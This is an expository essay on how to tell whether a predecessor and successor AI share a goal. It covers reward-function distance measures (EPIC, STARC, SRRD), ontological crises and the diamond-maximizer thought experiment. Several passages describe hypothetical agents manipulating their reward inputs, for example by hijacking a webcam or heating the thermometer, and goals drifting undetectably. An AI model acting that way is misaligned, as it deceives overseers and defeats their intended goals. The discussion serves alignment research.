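# Comparing the goals of AI systems that use different concepts

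## What does it take for two AI systems to have the same goal?

An AI system that plans ahead pursues a goal, which someone has to state in some vocabulary. That vocabulary is usually the set of categories the system itself uses to describe the world and predict what its actions will do. Developers regularly replace AI systems, either by retraining them or by building new ones, and the later system may not use the same categories. If it does not, it is unclear what it would mean for the two systems to have the same goal, and how anyone could check.

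Suppose a house is getting a new heating controller. The current one, the predecessor, records whether each room is occupied or empty and warm or cold, and its goal is to keep occupied rooms warm. Its replacement, the successor, learned from thermal cameras. It tracks warm shapes, draughts and surface temperatures, and has no entry for "occupied". A person leaning in to fetch a coat, a sleeping dog and an armchair that someone left a minute ago all show up as warm shapes. Whether the successor still has the goal "keep occupied rooms warm" depends on how we interpret "occupied" in terms of warm shapes. The predecessor's goal does not settle this, because the predecessor never had to distinguish these cases.

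The question has grown more pressing because AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, though people still supplied the goals and Anthropic was "not there yet" on a system that designs its own successor. In September 2026, the company rated 26% of its AI research and development as work that Claude "leads", according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). In November, the independent evaluator METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

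### Utility functions over the same states

An AI system's world model is the part that represents how things are and predicts the results of actions. The model's ontology is the set of categories, states and variables it uses to describe the world. A utility function assigns each state of the world, as the system describes it, a number for how much the system wants it. Few AI systems store a utility function that an engineer could read, and it is disputed whether any utility function fits the behaviour of a large language model. The formal work starts with the easier case, in which both systems' utility functions are known.

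Suppose first that two heating controllers share an ontology with three states for a room: occupied and cold, empty, and occupied and warm. One controller assigns these states utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and the other assigns 5, 7 and 9. The second set is the first multiplied by two with five added, so the two controllers have the same preferences, including over uncertain outcomes. For example, if an option has an equal chance of leading to "occupied and cold" or "occupied and warm", both controllers value it the same as an empty room, the first at 1 and the second at 7. If the chance of warmth rises to 60%, both prefer the gamble to an empty room, by 1.2 to 1 and by 7.4 to 7. Multiplying every utility by a positive number and adding a constant changes every average of utilities in the same way, so it never changes which of two averages is larger.

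The converse also holds. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) restates the result that two utility functions give the same preferences between all probability distributions over outcomes only if they differ by a positive scale and a constant. Ranking the states in the same order is therefore not enough. A third controller with values (0, 1, 10) ranks the three states in the same order, but it values the even gamble at 5 and so chooses it over an empty room.

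We can check whether two such functions agree by choosing the same reference state for both, subtracting its value from every value, and dividing each resulting list by its length (the square root of the sum of squares). They agree if the results match. With the first state as the reference, (0, 1, 2) and (5, 7, 9) both become (0, 0.45, 0.89), while (0, 1, 10) becomes (0, 0.10, 1.00). This procedure removes the differences that don't affect any choice. The methods for reward functions work the same way, but they have to remove more such differences.

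### Different rewards, same behaviour

Many AI systems take long sequences of actions and are trained on a score for each step. A reward function gives each step a score, called a reward, based on the state, the action and the next state. The return is the sum of these rewards over time, discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the second reward is multiplied by γ, the third by γ², and so on. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. The standard formal model of such a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, the discount factor and the reward function.

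Scale matters as little here as it did for utilities, but there is a second and less obvious freedom, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) described in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. Then a new reward function

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

has the same optimal policies as R. The name for this change is potential-based shaping, and engineers use it to give a learning system hints on the way to a distant reward.

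A corridor with three positions shows how different the two functions can look. Let R pay 1 for reaching the exit and nothing otherwise, let γ be 0.9, and let the potentials be 1 at the entrance, 2 at the halfway point and 0 at the exit. The shaped function R′ then pays 0.8 for reaching the halfway point and charges 1 for reaching the exit. Read at face value, it looks like a goal of getting halfway and no further. The returns tell another story:

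| Route | Return under R | Return under R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the exit | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Wait one step, then walk to the exit | 0.81 | −0.19 |
| Stay at the entrance for ever | 0.00 | −1.00 |

Every route loses exactly 1, the potential of the entrance, so the order of the routes and the gaps between them stay the same. Along any route, the γΦ that a step adds on entering a state cancels the −Φ that the next step subtracts on leaving it, because the next step is discounted by one more factor of γ. Over T steps, only γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state) remains. The first term approaches zero as the route grows longer, and no policy can affect the second, because the first state is fixed before the policy acts.

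Ng and colleagues also proved that this is the only kind of added reward guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the environment. In the corridor, a bonus of 0.8 for each arrival at the halfway point, with no penalty for leaving it, would make pacing back and forth worth about 4.2 and walking straight out only 1.7. Tasks that end after a finite number of steps also require every state in which the task can end to have potential zero, a condition that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) restates from earlier work. Without this condition, if a building had two exits and one of them had potential 5, shaping would add a preference for that exit that was not in the original reward.

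*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022), by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, extended the 1999 result to the full set of changes that leave the optimal policies as they are. One of these changes, which they call S′-redistribution, alters the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average the same. For example, if an action leads to either of two rooms with equal probability, a reward of 2 for the first room and 0 for the second is equivalent to a reward of 1 for each. In a given environment, two reward functions put all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by potential-based shaping, a positive scale and S′-redistribution. This equivalence may not hold in a different environment. If the odds between the two rooms change to 90:10, the first reward function gives 1.8 on average while the second still gives 1. So "the same goal" can mean agreement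 in the world as it is now or agreement in any world the system might meet, and the available measures differ on which of these they test.

### EPIC

Systems trained on different reward functions can behave the same way until their circumstances change, so comparing reward functions by watching the trained systems can mislead. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a user who prefers place A to place B and B to C, and a system that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The system goes to A, as the user wishes, so watching it doesn't reveal the fault. If the way to A is blocked, it goes to C, the place the user likes least. The paper's alternative, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance, compares the two reward functions directly and needs no trained policy.

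The calculation has two steps. The first, canonical shaping, turns each reward function into a standard form that is the same for all its shaped versions:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

S and S′ are independent random states, A is a random action, and E is the average over them. The formula takes the reward for a step, adds γ times the average reward for steps out of the state where it ends, then subtracts the average reward for steps out of the state where it began and γ times the average reward over all steps. Raising the potential of the starting state lowers the reward for the step and the average over steps out of that state by the same amount, so subtracting the average cancels the drop. The added term cancels changes in the end state's potential in the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

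Suppose a world has two states, X and Y, and a single action. The reward function R gives 1 for each step that ends in Y, the discount factor γ is 0.5, and R′ is R shaped with a potential of 0 for X and 2 for Y.

| Step | R | R′ | Canonical form of R | Canonical form of R′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X to X | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| X to Y | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Y to X | 0 | −2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Y to Y | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

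The second step measures how strongly the two canonical forms correlate. The Pearson distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation coefficient, which doesn't change when either form is multiplied by a positive constant. The distance runs from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for perfect opposition. In the example, the raw columns for R and R′ correlate at 0.71 and the canonical columns at 1, so the EPIC distance is 0.

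Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance between two reward functions limits the regret from pursuing the second in place of the first. Regret is the return, measured by the first function, that is lost by following the policy that is optimal for the second. It is at most 16K‖R‖₂/(1 − γ) times the EPIC distance, where ‖R‖₂ is the size of the first reward function and K measures how badly the sample of steps used in the comparison under-represents the steps that the two optimal policies take. The bound holds even in environments that neither system has seen, which no test of behaviour can guarantee. But it can be very loose, because with a uniform sample K may be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions, or 40,000 for 100 states and four actions.

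The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. In a 3 × 3 grid, EPIC correctly assigned distance 0 to a sparse reward and a dense one that look nothing alike, since one is a rescaled and shaped version of the other. Two other rewards, Path and Cliff, have the same optimal policy as long as every move succeeds, so a test of behaviour might well have treated them as equivalent, but EPIC put them 0.27 apart. When the floor is slippery, the best policy for Cliff takes a detour with a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of a fall with a penalty of 4.

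The same study trained four reward functions from data in a maze task and measured how far each was from the true one on a broad sample of steps. The two closest, at distances of 0.026 and 0.057, produced policies with returns of −5.5 and −5.6, against −5.2 for the true reward. The other two, at 0.40 and 0.89, produced policies with returns of −27 and −31. The study then moved the maze's wall and trained new policies on the same reward functions. The close pair returned −6.3 and −5.0, against −6.6 for the true reward, and the distant pair returned −23 and −29. The distance therefore separated good reward functions from bad ones even in a layout where the old policies would have walked into the wall, although it did not rank the close pair correctly there, since the one at 0.057 did better than the one at 0.026.

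A fifth reward function, Mirage, was designed to mislead. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gives a higher reward. On the steps an expert takes, the approximate method found Mirage as close to the true reward as the true reward was to itself, because experts never go near the spot. Yet a policy trained on Mirage did about as badly as the worst of the others. Only a sample that mixed expert and random steps revealed the difference, with a measured distance of 0.40. Gleave and colleagues conclude that the results of any method that treats a reward model as a black box apply only to the steps it tests. This is a serious limit for checking a successor system, since an overseer would want to find a goal that differs only in rarely visited situations.

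### STARC

Skalse and colleagues wanted a measure on which a small distance guarantees little regret and a large distance guarantees that substantial regret is possible. Their STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) family generalises the recipe in three steps.

The first step in comparing two reward functions is to canonicalise them, which means mapping each to a representative shared by all functions that differ from it only by potential-based shaping and S′-redistribution. One method, Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL), uses any fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random. For each state and action, it computes the action's advantage, which is the expected return from taking the action and then following the fixed policy, minus the expected return from following the policy from the start. The second step is to normalise each canonicalised function by dividing it by its size, which removes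 differences in scale. The third is to measure the distance between the two normalised functions, using any of a broad range of ordinary distance measures.

Geometrically, each reward function is a vector in a space with one dimension for every possible step. Canonicalising removes the dimensions that don't affect how policies are ranked, and normalising places every function on the surface of a sphere. The distance between two points on the sphere then corresponds to the angle between two goals. Skalse and colleagues proved that this distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and that it gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret. They also proved that any other measure with both properties agrees with theirs up to constant factors.

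Skalse and colleagues argue that EPIC fails on both counts. Its upper bound on regret depends on the size of the reward function, when the relevant quantity is the gap between the best and the worst return that any policy can achieve. The size can be arbitrarily large while the gap is tiny, so a loss that is small relative to the size may be most of the gap. EPIC also provides no lower bound, because some pairs of reward functions have a positive EPIC distance although they order all policies identically in every environment. Skalse and colleagues make a similar criticism of DARD, a variant of EPIC by Wulfe and colleagues (2022) that takes account of which steps the environment allows. In their counterexample, three states follow one another in a fixed cycle whatever the system does. Two reward functions give zero reward on the cycle and differ only on steps that can never happen. DARD assigns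 them a positive distance, though every policy has zero return under both.

Gleave and colleagues had already acknowledged that EPIC lacks a lower bound, and pointed out that no measure can provide one for arbitrary environments. If the next state is random whatever the system does, all policies earn the same reward, so replacing any goal with another does no harm. The disagreement is over whether the comparison should include the environment. EPIC leaves it out, so it applies even to environments nobody has described yet. STARC needs the environment, at least in the form of samples. *STARC* argues that one can use the dynamics of whatever environment the system will work in. That is reasonable for evaluating a reward model before a known deployment, but less reassuring for a successor that will act in places its developers did not foresee, where two goals that were equivalent under the old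 transition probabilities may no longer be.

On average, STARC predicts regret better than EPIC and DARD. Skalse and colleagues generated random tasks with 32 states and four actions and compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions. EPIC's distance correlated with regret at 0.778, DARD's at 0.782 and the VAL version of STARC's at 0.856. The choice of how to measure size and distance mattered a great deal, and a different choice lowered the correlation for EPIC's canonical form to 0.052. Results were less encouraging in a simulated robot arm with continuous states, where the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it should have been 0 but was estimated from samples at 0.90. The estimated distance from the true reward was 1.26 for a reward with an added second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. These distances are in the right order,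 which Skalse and colleagues consider enough for ranking candidates, but they can't be used to certify that two goals are identical.

### When most steps never happen

Canonical shaping averages over steps between all pairs of states, but in most environments the great majority of those steps are impossible. In a 10 × 10 grid, there are at least 10,000 conceivable steps from one square to another, and a robot that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. If the rewards are known only for steps that occurred, the rewards for the other steps are missing, and EPIC's averages come out wrong. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) addresses this problem.

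They show the effect in a world of eight states. Every reward is 1 plus random shaping, so a sound method should return the same canonical value each time. Over 1,000 trials, EPIC did so when the data included every step. The standard deviation of its results was 2.84 with a third of the steps missing and 7.36 with 77% missing. The missing steps had allowed shaping to affect the comparison, even though shaping makes no difference to behaviour.

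Their remedy, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), adds terms to the canonical form so that most of its averages run over steps in the record. They prove that if the record contains almost all the steps the environment naturally produces, SRRD's worst-case leftover from shaping is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's. In 20 × 20 worlds where the agent could move only to adjacent squares, the record contained fewer than 10% of conceivable steps. EPIC did hardly better there than comparing the raw rewards, and SRRD did much better than both. They also used the distances to guess which of several agents had produced a given reward function, in settings from StarCraft II to hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 comparisons, but the margins were often small, and on the hospital data even SRRD identified the agent only about 60% of the time.

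Nyanhongo and colleagues also object to the amount of computation STARC can require. VAL requires estimating the returns of a fixed policy, which can take as much computation as the training that direct comparison is meant to avoid. Their own method is narrower because it removes only potential-based shaping. They leave open what happens when two reward functions differ by noise or by other kinds of shaping, as functions learned from data commonly do.

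Despite these differences, the methods are useful where they apply. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends distance measures for offline checks when a dataset with the true rewards exists. When a predecessor hands over to a successor, the predecessor's reward function could supply those true rewards.

### When the states are not the same

EPIC, STARC and SRRD all assume that the two reward functions have steps in common, because each method correlates or subtracts the rewards the two functions give to the same step (s, a, s′). Gleave and colleagues define equivalence for a fixed set of states and actions. Skalse and colleagues place all reward functions in one space whose dimensions are the possible steps. Nyanhongo and colleagues compare two records only on the steps that appear in both. If the thermal-camera controller has no state "occupied and warm",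 it has no reward to compare for steps involving that state, so the distance between the two goals is undefined rather than large.

Research on transfer learning, which reuses what a system learned on one task for another, faces the same obstacle. Visús, García and Fernández (2021) note in *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* that when two tasks do not share their states or actions, someone has to build functions that map the states and actions of one task to those of the other. This requires knowing how the tasks are related as well as whether they are. Some techniques in their survey find matches automatically. Bisimulation metrics, for instance, pair up states whose rewards and transitions are similar. That makes sense for transfer, but it is circular as a test of whether two systems share a goal, because it uses agreement between the rewards to decide which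 states correspond.

Two ontologies can fail to line up in four ways, and the heating controllers can illustrate each of them.

- The successor's categories may be finer. It tracks each person's position and skin temperature, so the single state "occupied and warm" splits into thousands. In some of them one person is comfortable and another sits shivering by the window. An ontology map, a function that takes each new state to an old one, would let all of them inherit the old value of 2, but someone has to decide whether the room with the shivering person belongs under "warm".

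- The successor's categories may be coarser. Suppose it merges "empty" and "occupied and warm" into a single state, "no heating needed". The old values were 1 and 2. An average of 1.5 is right only if the two cases are equally common. In a house that stands empty nine days in ten it would be 1.1, so the value of the merged state now depends on how people use the house as well as on the goal.

- The categories may cut across each other. The successor divides the house by air currents, and one of its zones takes in the half of the living room nearest the stove together with part of the hallway. Knowing that the zone is warm does not tell anyone whether the living room is, and knowing the state of the living room does not fix the state of the zone. Neither description contains the other, so splitting alone or merging alone cannot bring them into line.

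- A category may have no counterpart. The successor might predict the demand for heat from electricity use and the opening of doors, accurately, with nothing in its world model that stands for people. The goal of keeping occupied rooms warm then refers to something the successor does not represent, the situation known as an ontological crisis. The gap can also run the other way. If the successor can detect mould growing behind a wall, it represents a state to which the predecessor never gave a value, and the old goal does not say whether that state is good, bad or of no account.

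## What happens to a goal when the concepts it is stated in are replaced?

An agent that learns may replace the ontology in which its designers stated its goal, and the goal may then have no meaning in the new one. Peter de Blanc (2011) described this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. The agent's programmers defined its utility function on the states of the old ontology, but the agent now takes the new one to be the more accurate model of its environment. It predicts the results of its actions in the new ontology, where its utility function is undefined, so it cannot tell which result is better. This is an ontological crisis, and the agent cannot plan towards its goal until it resolves the crisis.

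De Blanc's example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. In its model, temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so its utility function takes that movement as input. When the agent adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, the utility function loses its input. Quantum physics does have a definition of temperature, based on how energy spreads over a system's possible states, but physicists had to work it out, and they could check it against thermometers. Nothing in a rule about moving atoms would have led the agent to that definition.

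De Blanc points out that an agent forbidden to change its ontology would not be very powerful. But programmers can write a utility function by hand only over an ontology they understand, usually one they designed, and an ontology that the agent learned from experience may make no sense to them. So they state the goal in simple terms, and the agent later pursues it in other terms.

### The diamond maximizer

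Human values are vague, so Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tests whether a goal that looks perfectly precise avoids the problem. He does this in *Ontology identification problem*, a page on Arbital, a reference site he founded. The task is to write a program, the diamond maximizer, that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. To set aside other difficulties, Yudkowsky assumes that the program has unlimited computing power, runs on a processor separate from the world it acts on, and meets no other agent like itself.

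Two gaps remain between the definition and a working program. Yudkowsky calls the first the unknown substrate. A carbon atom has a nucleus with six protons, and protons consist of quarks, but nobody knows whether something underlies quarks, so the programmers cannot define diamond in terms of the universe's ultimate constituents. The second is the unknown representation. Programmers who knew all of physics would still have to find the diamonds inside the agent's model of the world. A tutorial on the same problem, LessWrong's *ontology identification*, describes the substrate as an unknown territory and the representation as an unknown map.

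The gap in representation is easiest to see in AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by Marcus Hutter. AIXI's hypotheses about the world are all the computer programs that could turn its actions into its sensory inputs. It gives shorter programs more weight, drops those that predict wrongly, and takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Suppose one program has predicted the pixels from AIXI's webcam accurately for years. It presumably contains some model of what lies beyond the camera. AIXI's programmers know the pixel format, so they can read the predictions, but they have no rule for finding a diamond in the rest of the program. In Yudkowsky's most extreme case, the program simulates a universe in which an intelligent civilisation evolves and works out what the camera will show next. To count diamonds, the utility function would have to decode that civilisation's thoughts.

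Yudkowsky therefore considers an agent, which he calls AIXI-atomic, whose programmers know about atoms but not nuclei and allow it to consider only simulated universes of classical atoms. Each carbon atom appears in the simulation as a type-6 object with a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects. Every hypothesis the agent can consider uses this representation, so the utility function works on all of them.

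The real universe is quantum-mechanical, so none of AIXI-atomic's hypotheses describes it directly. When the agent sees the results of nuclear and quantum experiments, it has to explain them with classical atoms. The simplest such explanation is probably an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, which simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. On this hypothesis, everything the agent sees is a simulation, and the only classical carbon atoms are outside it, in the universe that contains the computer. The agent then acts to increase the expected amount of diamond in that outside universe. Yudkowsky says it is not obvious how the agent would behave, but there is no reason to expect it to make diamonds in our universe.

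The same thing happens if the agent can believe in quantum universes but its utility function gives them all the same value. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.999999 to a quantum universe and 0.000001 to a classical one that contains the giant computer. Plan A would make a billion diamonds in the quantum universe and none outside it, while Plan B would make one diamond outside the quantum universe and none in it. A person who wanted diamonds would choose Plan A. But the quantum universe contains no type-6 objects, so the utility function returns 0 for it, and Plan A scores 0 while Plan B scores 0.000001. If the function returned 7 for every quantum universe, both scores would rise by the same amount and the agent would still choose Plan B. An agent that gives quantum universes zero probability, as AIXI-atomic does, makes the same choice. In effect, both agents value only diamonds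 made of carbon atoms that have no parts.

Today's programmers could state the goal in terms of quantum fields instead of classical atoms. That would avoid this particular failure, but people have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and a later discovery could cause a similar one.

### Rebinding a utility function

Common sense suggests that, on learning about nuclei, the agent should have concluded that a carbon atom is a six-proton nucleus with its electrons, and changed its utility function to count those. Yudkowsky calls the task of producing this behaviour utility rebinding, and writes that there are no candidate formulas for it. But de Blanc had proposed one, a mapping from new states to old ones, though it covers only models with a finite number of states and is impractical for large ones.

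People who value warmth can go on valuing it after they learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* uses this case to argue that the discovery doesn't make heat an illusion, since warm water is still warm. Carrying the value over to the new description is easy here because heat and disordered motion match so well. It is harder when the new description makes distinctions that the old one lacked. For example, the discovery of neutrons raises the question of whether carbon-14 counts as carbon.

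Developers would probably meet this problem before an agent discovered new physics. Instead of simulating the world atom by atom, a realistic agent would use what Yudkowsky calls a multi-level map, with wings for thinking about aerodynamics, atoms for chemistry and nuclei for nuclear engineering. It would look for more efficient ways to store and compute these things, and would find a better way to represent diamonds long before it discovered anything new about what diamonds are. The LessWrong tutorial gives the example of a programmer who shows the agent graphite, buckytubes and a diamond, and notes which parts of its model respond. The agent then revises its representation to save computation, and the programmer no longer knows where the concept of carbon is. The diamonds and the laws of physics are unchanged, but the utility function now reads the wrong part of the model.

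The same distinction limits one philosophical reply to the problem. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* rejects "reductive utility", the view that a rational agent's preferences attach to complete physical configurations of the universe. If a goal can attach directly to diamonds, described at the scale at which people handle them, then it still refers to something after a discovery about quarks. This helps a great deal with the unknown substrate but little with the unknown representation, since the agent's high-level concept of a diamond can also move or change when the agent reorganises its model.

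The multi-level map might still help. If the agent links its goal to a high-level concept, "that sparkly hard stuff", and links that concept to carbon atoms, a change at the lower level would leave the first link in place. Yudkowsky also suggests giving the agent a description to search for, such as objects of one kind that are each bonded to four others of the same kind in a tetrahedral pattern, and repeating the search whenever the model changes. Both ideas require knowing a good deal about how the model works. He found no formal account of how even an agent with unlimited computing power could reason with maps at several levels.

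An agent that is unsure how to reinterpret its goal could also ask its programmers, but "programmer" is another concept from its old model. If its instructions describe programmers as things made of carbon atoms, and its new model contains only quantum fields, it may not know whom to ask. The change in concepts that made its goal unclear could therefore also prevent it from asking for help.

### Goals over sensory inputs

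When an agent's theory of the world changes, the part of its ontology that covers its sensory inputs need not change, because its observations still arrive as the same kinds of signal. De Blanc notes that a designer could avoid ontological crises by defining the utility function entirely on sequences of sensory inputs. AIXI is built this way, since its goal is to maximise the numbers it receives through its reward channel. This approach would be ideal for comparing two systems. Two heating controllers with the same thermometer could each assign a utility to every sequence of readings, and anyone could compare the two lists without knowing what either controller believed about rooms or people.

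De Blanc rejects the approach because the people who build an agent want it to change the world, and its inputs are only a proxy for those changes. A reward signal also comes from a system outside the utility function, and the agent may try to manipulate that system. In Yudkowsky's example, an agent whose goal is to see pictures of diamonds could build a machine that takes control of its webcam and shows it such pictures for ever. Likewise, a heating controller that maximises warm readings could achieve its goal with a small heater beside the thermometer in a freezing house.

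The approach also requires the inputs to stay the same, which de Blanc assumes for his own method and lists as a restriction to lift in later work. A successor that has thermal cameras where its predecessor had occupancy sensors receives different signals, so a goal over the old sensor's readings is as undefined for it as a goal over "occupied rooms". A goal over inputs still applies if only the system's theory changes, but a successor may well have new sensors too.

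A compromise is to define the goal by what causes the inputs. The programmers would show the agent pictures of diamonds and tell it to maximise whatever produced them. But many things helped produce the pictures, including the diamond, the light that struck the camera, the geological pressure that formed the diamond and the laws of physics. The LessWrong tutorial suggests that several sets of labelled pictures might together single out the diamond, but treats choosing those sets as an open problem.

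### How bad could a crisis be?

AIXI-atomic shows one possible outcome in detail. In 2011, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a broader classification, which Pärnpuu (2016) reproduces in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*.

| What the crisis does | Armstrong's note | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| The world becomes incomprehensible to the AI | Very unlikely | None |
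| It scrambles the utility function, and the AI cannot affect the result | Uncertain how likely | Low |
| It scrambles the utility function, and the AI can affect the result | People may be able to detect the change | Very high |
| It adds a lot of noise to the utility function | Difficult to detect | Maximal |
| It adds some noise to the utility function | Small chance of a milder outcome, since some precautions may still work | High |

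Armstrong thinks the first outcome is unlikely. An agent usually changes its model because of its own observations and deductions, so it should be able to use the new one. He ranks the other outcomes mostly by whether people would notice them. People might notice a system with a bizarre goal, but one that pursues a distorted version of its old goal could look normal for a long time. The Mirage reward in the maze study was a distortion of this kind.

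The typology has no formal model behind it, and its two mild ratings are the easiest to dispute. Critics replied that an agent whose utility is very hard to affect may not sit idle, because it could gather resources in case it finds a way. Parts of a system, such as a component that manages memory or rewrites code, may also keep working unrestrained after the system's overall goal has lost its meaning. Armstrong later treated the subject as a matter of degree. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he described a range from a car painted a slightly different colour, which is plainly still a car, to extreme changes of ontology, where "it's really not clear what to do".

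A more basic objection to the typology is that an agent of the usual theoretical kind never has an ontological crisis. If its designers state its prior (the probabilities it starts with) and its utility function in the same ontology, new evidence only moves probability between hypotheses the agent already had. If none of those hypotheses fits the evidence, the agent becomes more and more confused, and if they are flexible enough, it explains the evidence in the old terms. Either way, the utility function still applies to everything the agent believes.

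The objection is right about AIXI-atomic, which never gives up classical atoms and whose utility function never stops working. But this makes the failure harder to see. Comparing its utility function state by state before and after the quantum experiments would show no difference, even though the agent has gone from making diamonds to trying to influence an imaginary universe outside our own. A goal can therefore fail by losing its meaning, as the temperature goal did, or by keeping a formal meaning that no longer matches what its designers intended.

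The objection also assumes that the hypotheses are fixed in advance and that the utility function covers all of them, which may not hold. De Blanc suggests meeting this condition by giving the agent probabilities over a list of many ontologies, stating the goal in one of them, and having a program translate it into all the others before the agent starts running. Someone would still have to solve the crisis at the design stage, and the solution would work only for ontologies on the list. Trained neural networks have no such list, because they form many of their concepts during training. A successor with its own concepts also has no utility function stated over them unless someone supplies one.

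### Revising a model and training a new one

De Blanc and Yudkowsky both describe a single agent that changes its mind about the world. Such an agent can see how its old terms relate to its new ones, which a successor may be unable to do. Suppose a diamond maximizer discovers the nucleus by experiment. It finds six protons in the nuclei of every sample that its old model classifies as carbon, and never six in samples of other elements. It thereby learns that "carbon atom" in the old model corresponds to "nucleus with six protons" in the new one. Philosophers of science call a statement that links the terms of two theories a bridge law. Pärnpuu argues that carrying a goal across is fairly straightforward when observation can supply such a law, and harder when it requires a broader understanding of the new theory, as a move to quantum physics probably does.

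According to a criticism posted on the Arbital page, an agent that learned what "programmer" means from experience can relearn the meaning the same way under a new physical theory. More likely, its beliefs about the word will adjust along with its beliefs about physics. On this view, the problem arises because the diamond example tempts people to write definitions by hand, which nobody would do with a serious goal. The criticism is convincing for gradual changes in one agent that keeps its experience. But it does not show that the agent's goal uses the updated concept, and the critic accepts that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a real problem.

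In current systems, a change of concepts may reach only part of an agent. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats belief revision as an open problem for agents whose beliefs may be spread across stored memories, summaries and the parameters of a neural network. Updating one of these may leave the others using the old concepts. Developers can also replace the network and keep the memories. In *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026), the agent consists of its identity, memory and executable code, and it remains the same agent when a different model takes over the reasoning. A note that reads "keep occupied rooms warm" would keep its wording, but the new model would interpret "occupied" with its own concepts.

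A successor trained from scratch lacks even that much. Neither system has used the other's concepts or gone through the discovery that connected the two sets, so nobody has the paired observations needed to learn a bridge law. A successor that learns from human writing does learn words such as "diamond" and "carbon", which partly link its concepts to the predecessor's. But this link covers only concepts that people have words for, and the successor may still draw their boundaries differently.

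Developers can try to create the missing evidence by running both systems on the same inputs. In the house, they could connect the old occupancy sensors and the new thermal cameras for a winter and record what each controller reports at the same times. The record would show how often "occupied" coincides with a warm shape, but only in the situations that came up. If no dog slept in the living room that winter, the record would not show whether the successor treats a dog as a person. If the developers had already removed the old sensors, they could not collect the record.

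Comparing the goals of a predecessor and a newly trained successor also requires judging how their concepts correspond. Suppose the successor heats an empty room. Its goal may differ from the old one, or the goal may be the same and the developers may have wrongly matched "warm shape" to "occupied". The developers cannot tell which from the behaviour alone. An agent that revises its own model still has its old utility function, so it can check a proposed translation against that function, and adopting a bad translation would leave it worse off by its own standards. A new successor has no such standard until training gives it a goal, so its developers have to check the translation.

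An overseer can learn something about the successor's world model from its choices. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that the behaviour of an agent that reliably achieves many different goals determines an approximate model of how its environment changes. To recover a probability, an overseer asks the agent to choose between two goals, making a certain change happen at most k times in n attempts or more than k times. The agent's first action shows which goal it chose. If the agent switches from one goal to the other at about k = 30 with 100 attempts, it puts the chance of the change on each attempt at roughly 30%. But the overseer has to name the states in each goal, so someone must already have matched "occupied" to warm shapes.

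## Can a goal be translated by mapping the new concepts onto the old?

An ontology map lets new states inherit the values of old ones, but someone has to supply the map. De Blanc devised a procedure that lets a computer find one for small models. The procedure compares only the two models' predictions, so nobody has to judge what the concepts mean.

### The ontology map

The procedure applies to what de Blanc calls finite state models. Such a model has a finite number of hidden states, which the agent does not observe directly. At each time step the agent acts, the model moves to a hidden state, and that state produces a sensor reading. The next state depends on the action and the previous state, the reading depends only on the current state, and both may be partly random. Two kinds of probability matrix describe the model completely. Each action has a transition matrix T, whose column for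 a given state lists the probability of each next state. A single output matrix A lists the probability of each sensor reading for each state. A model with four states, two actions and three possible readings has two 4 × 4 transition matrices and one 3 × 4 output matrix.

Let O₀ be the old ontology, O₁ the new one, and U the utility function that the programmers wrote for the states of O₀. The ontology map φ runs from new to old, since it is the new states that lack values. The translated goal is

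U′(s) = U(φ(s)), for each state s of O₁.

The map may give probabilities over old states instead of a single old state. The translated value is then the average of the old values, weighted by those probabilities. If φ maps a new state to an old state worth 2 with probability 0.7 and to one worth 0 with probability 0.3, the new state is worth 1.4. Every new state therefore gets a value between the lowest and highest old values. Even the room with mould behind its wall gets the value of whichever old room state it resembles.

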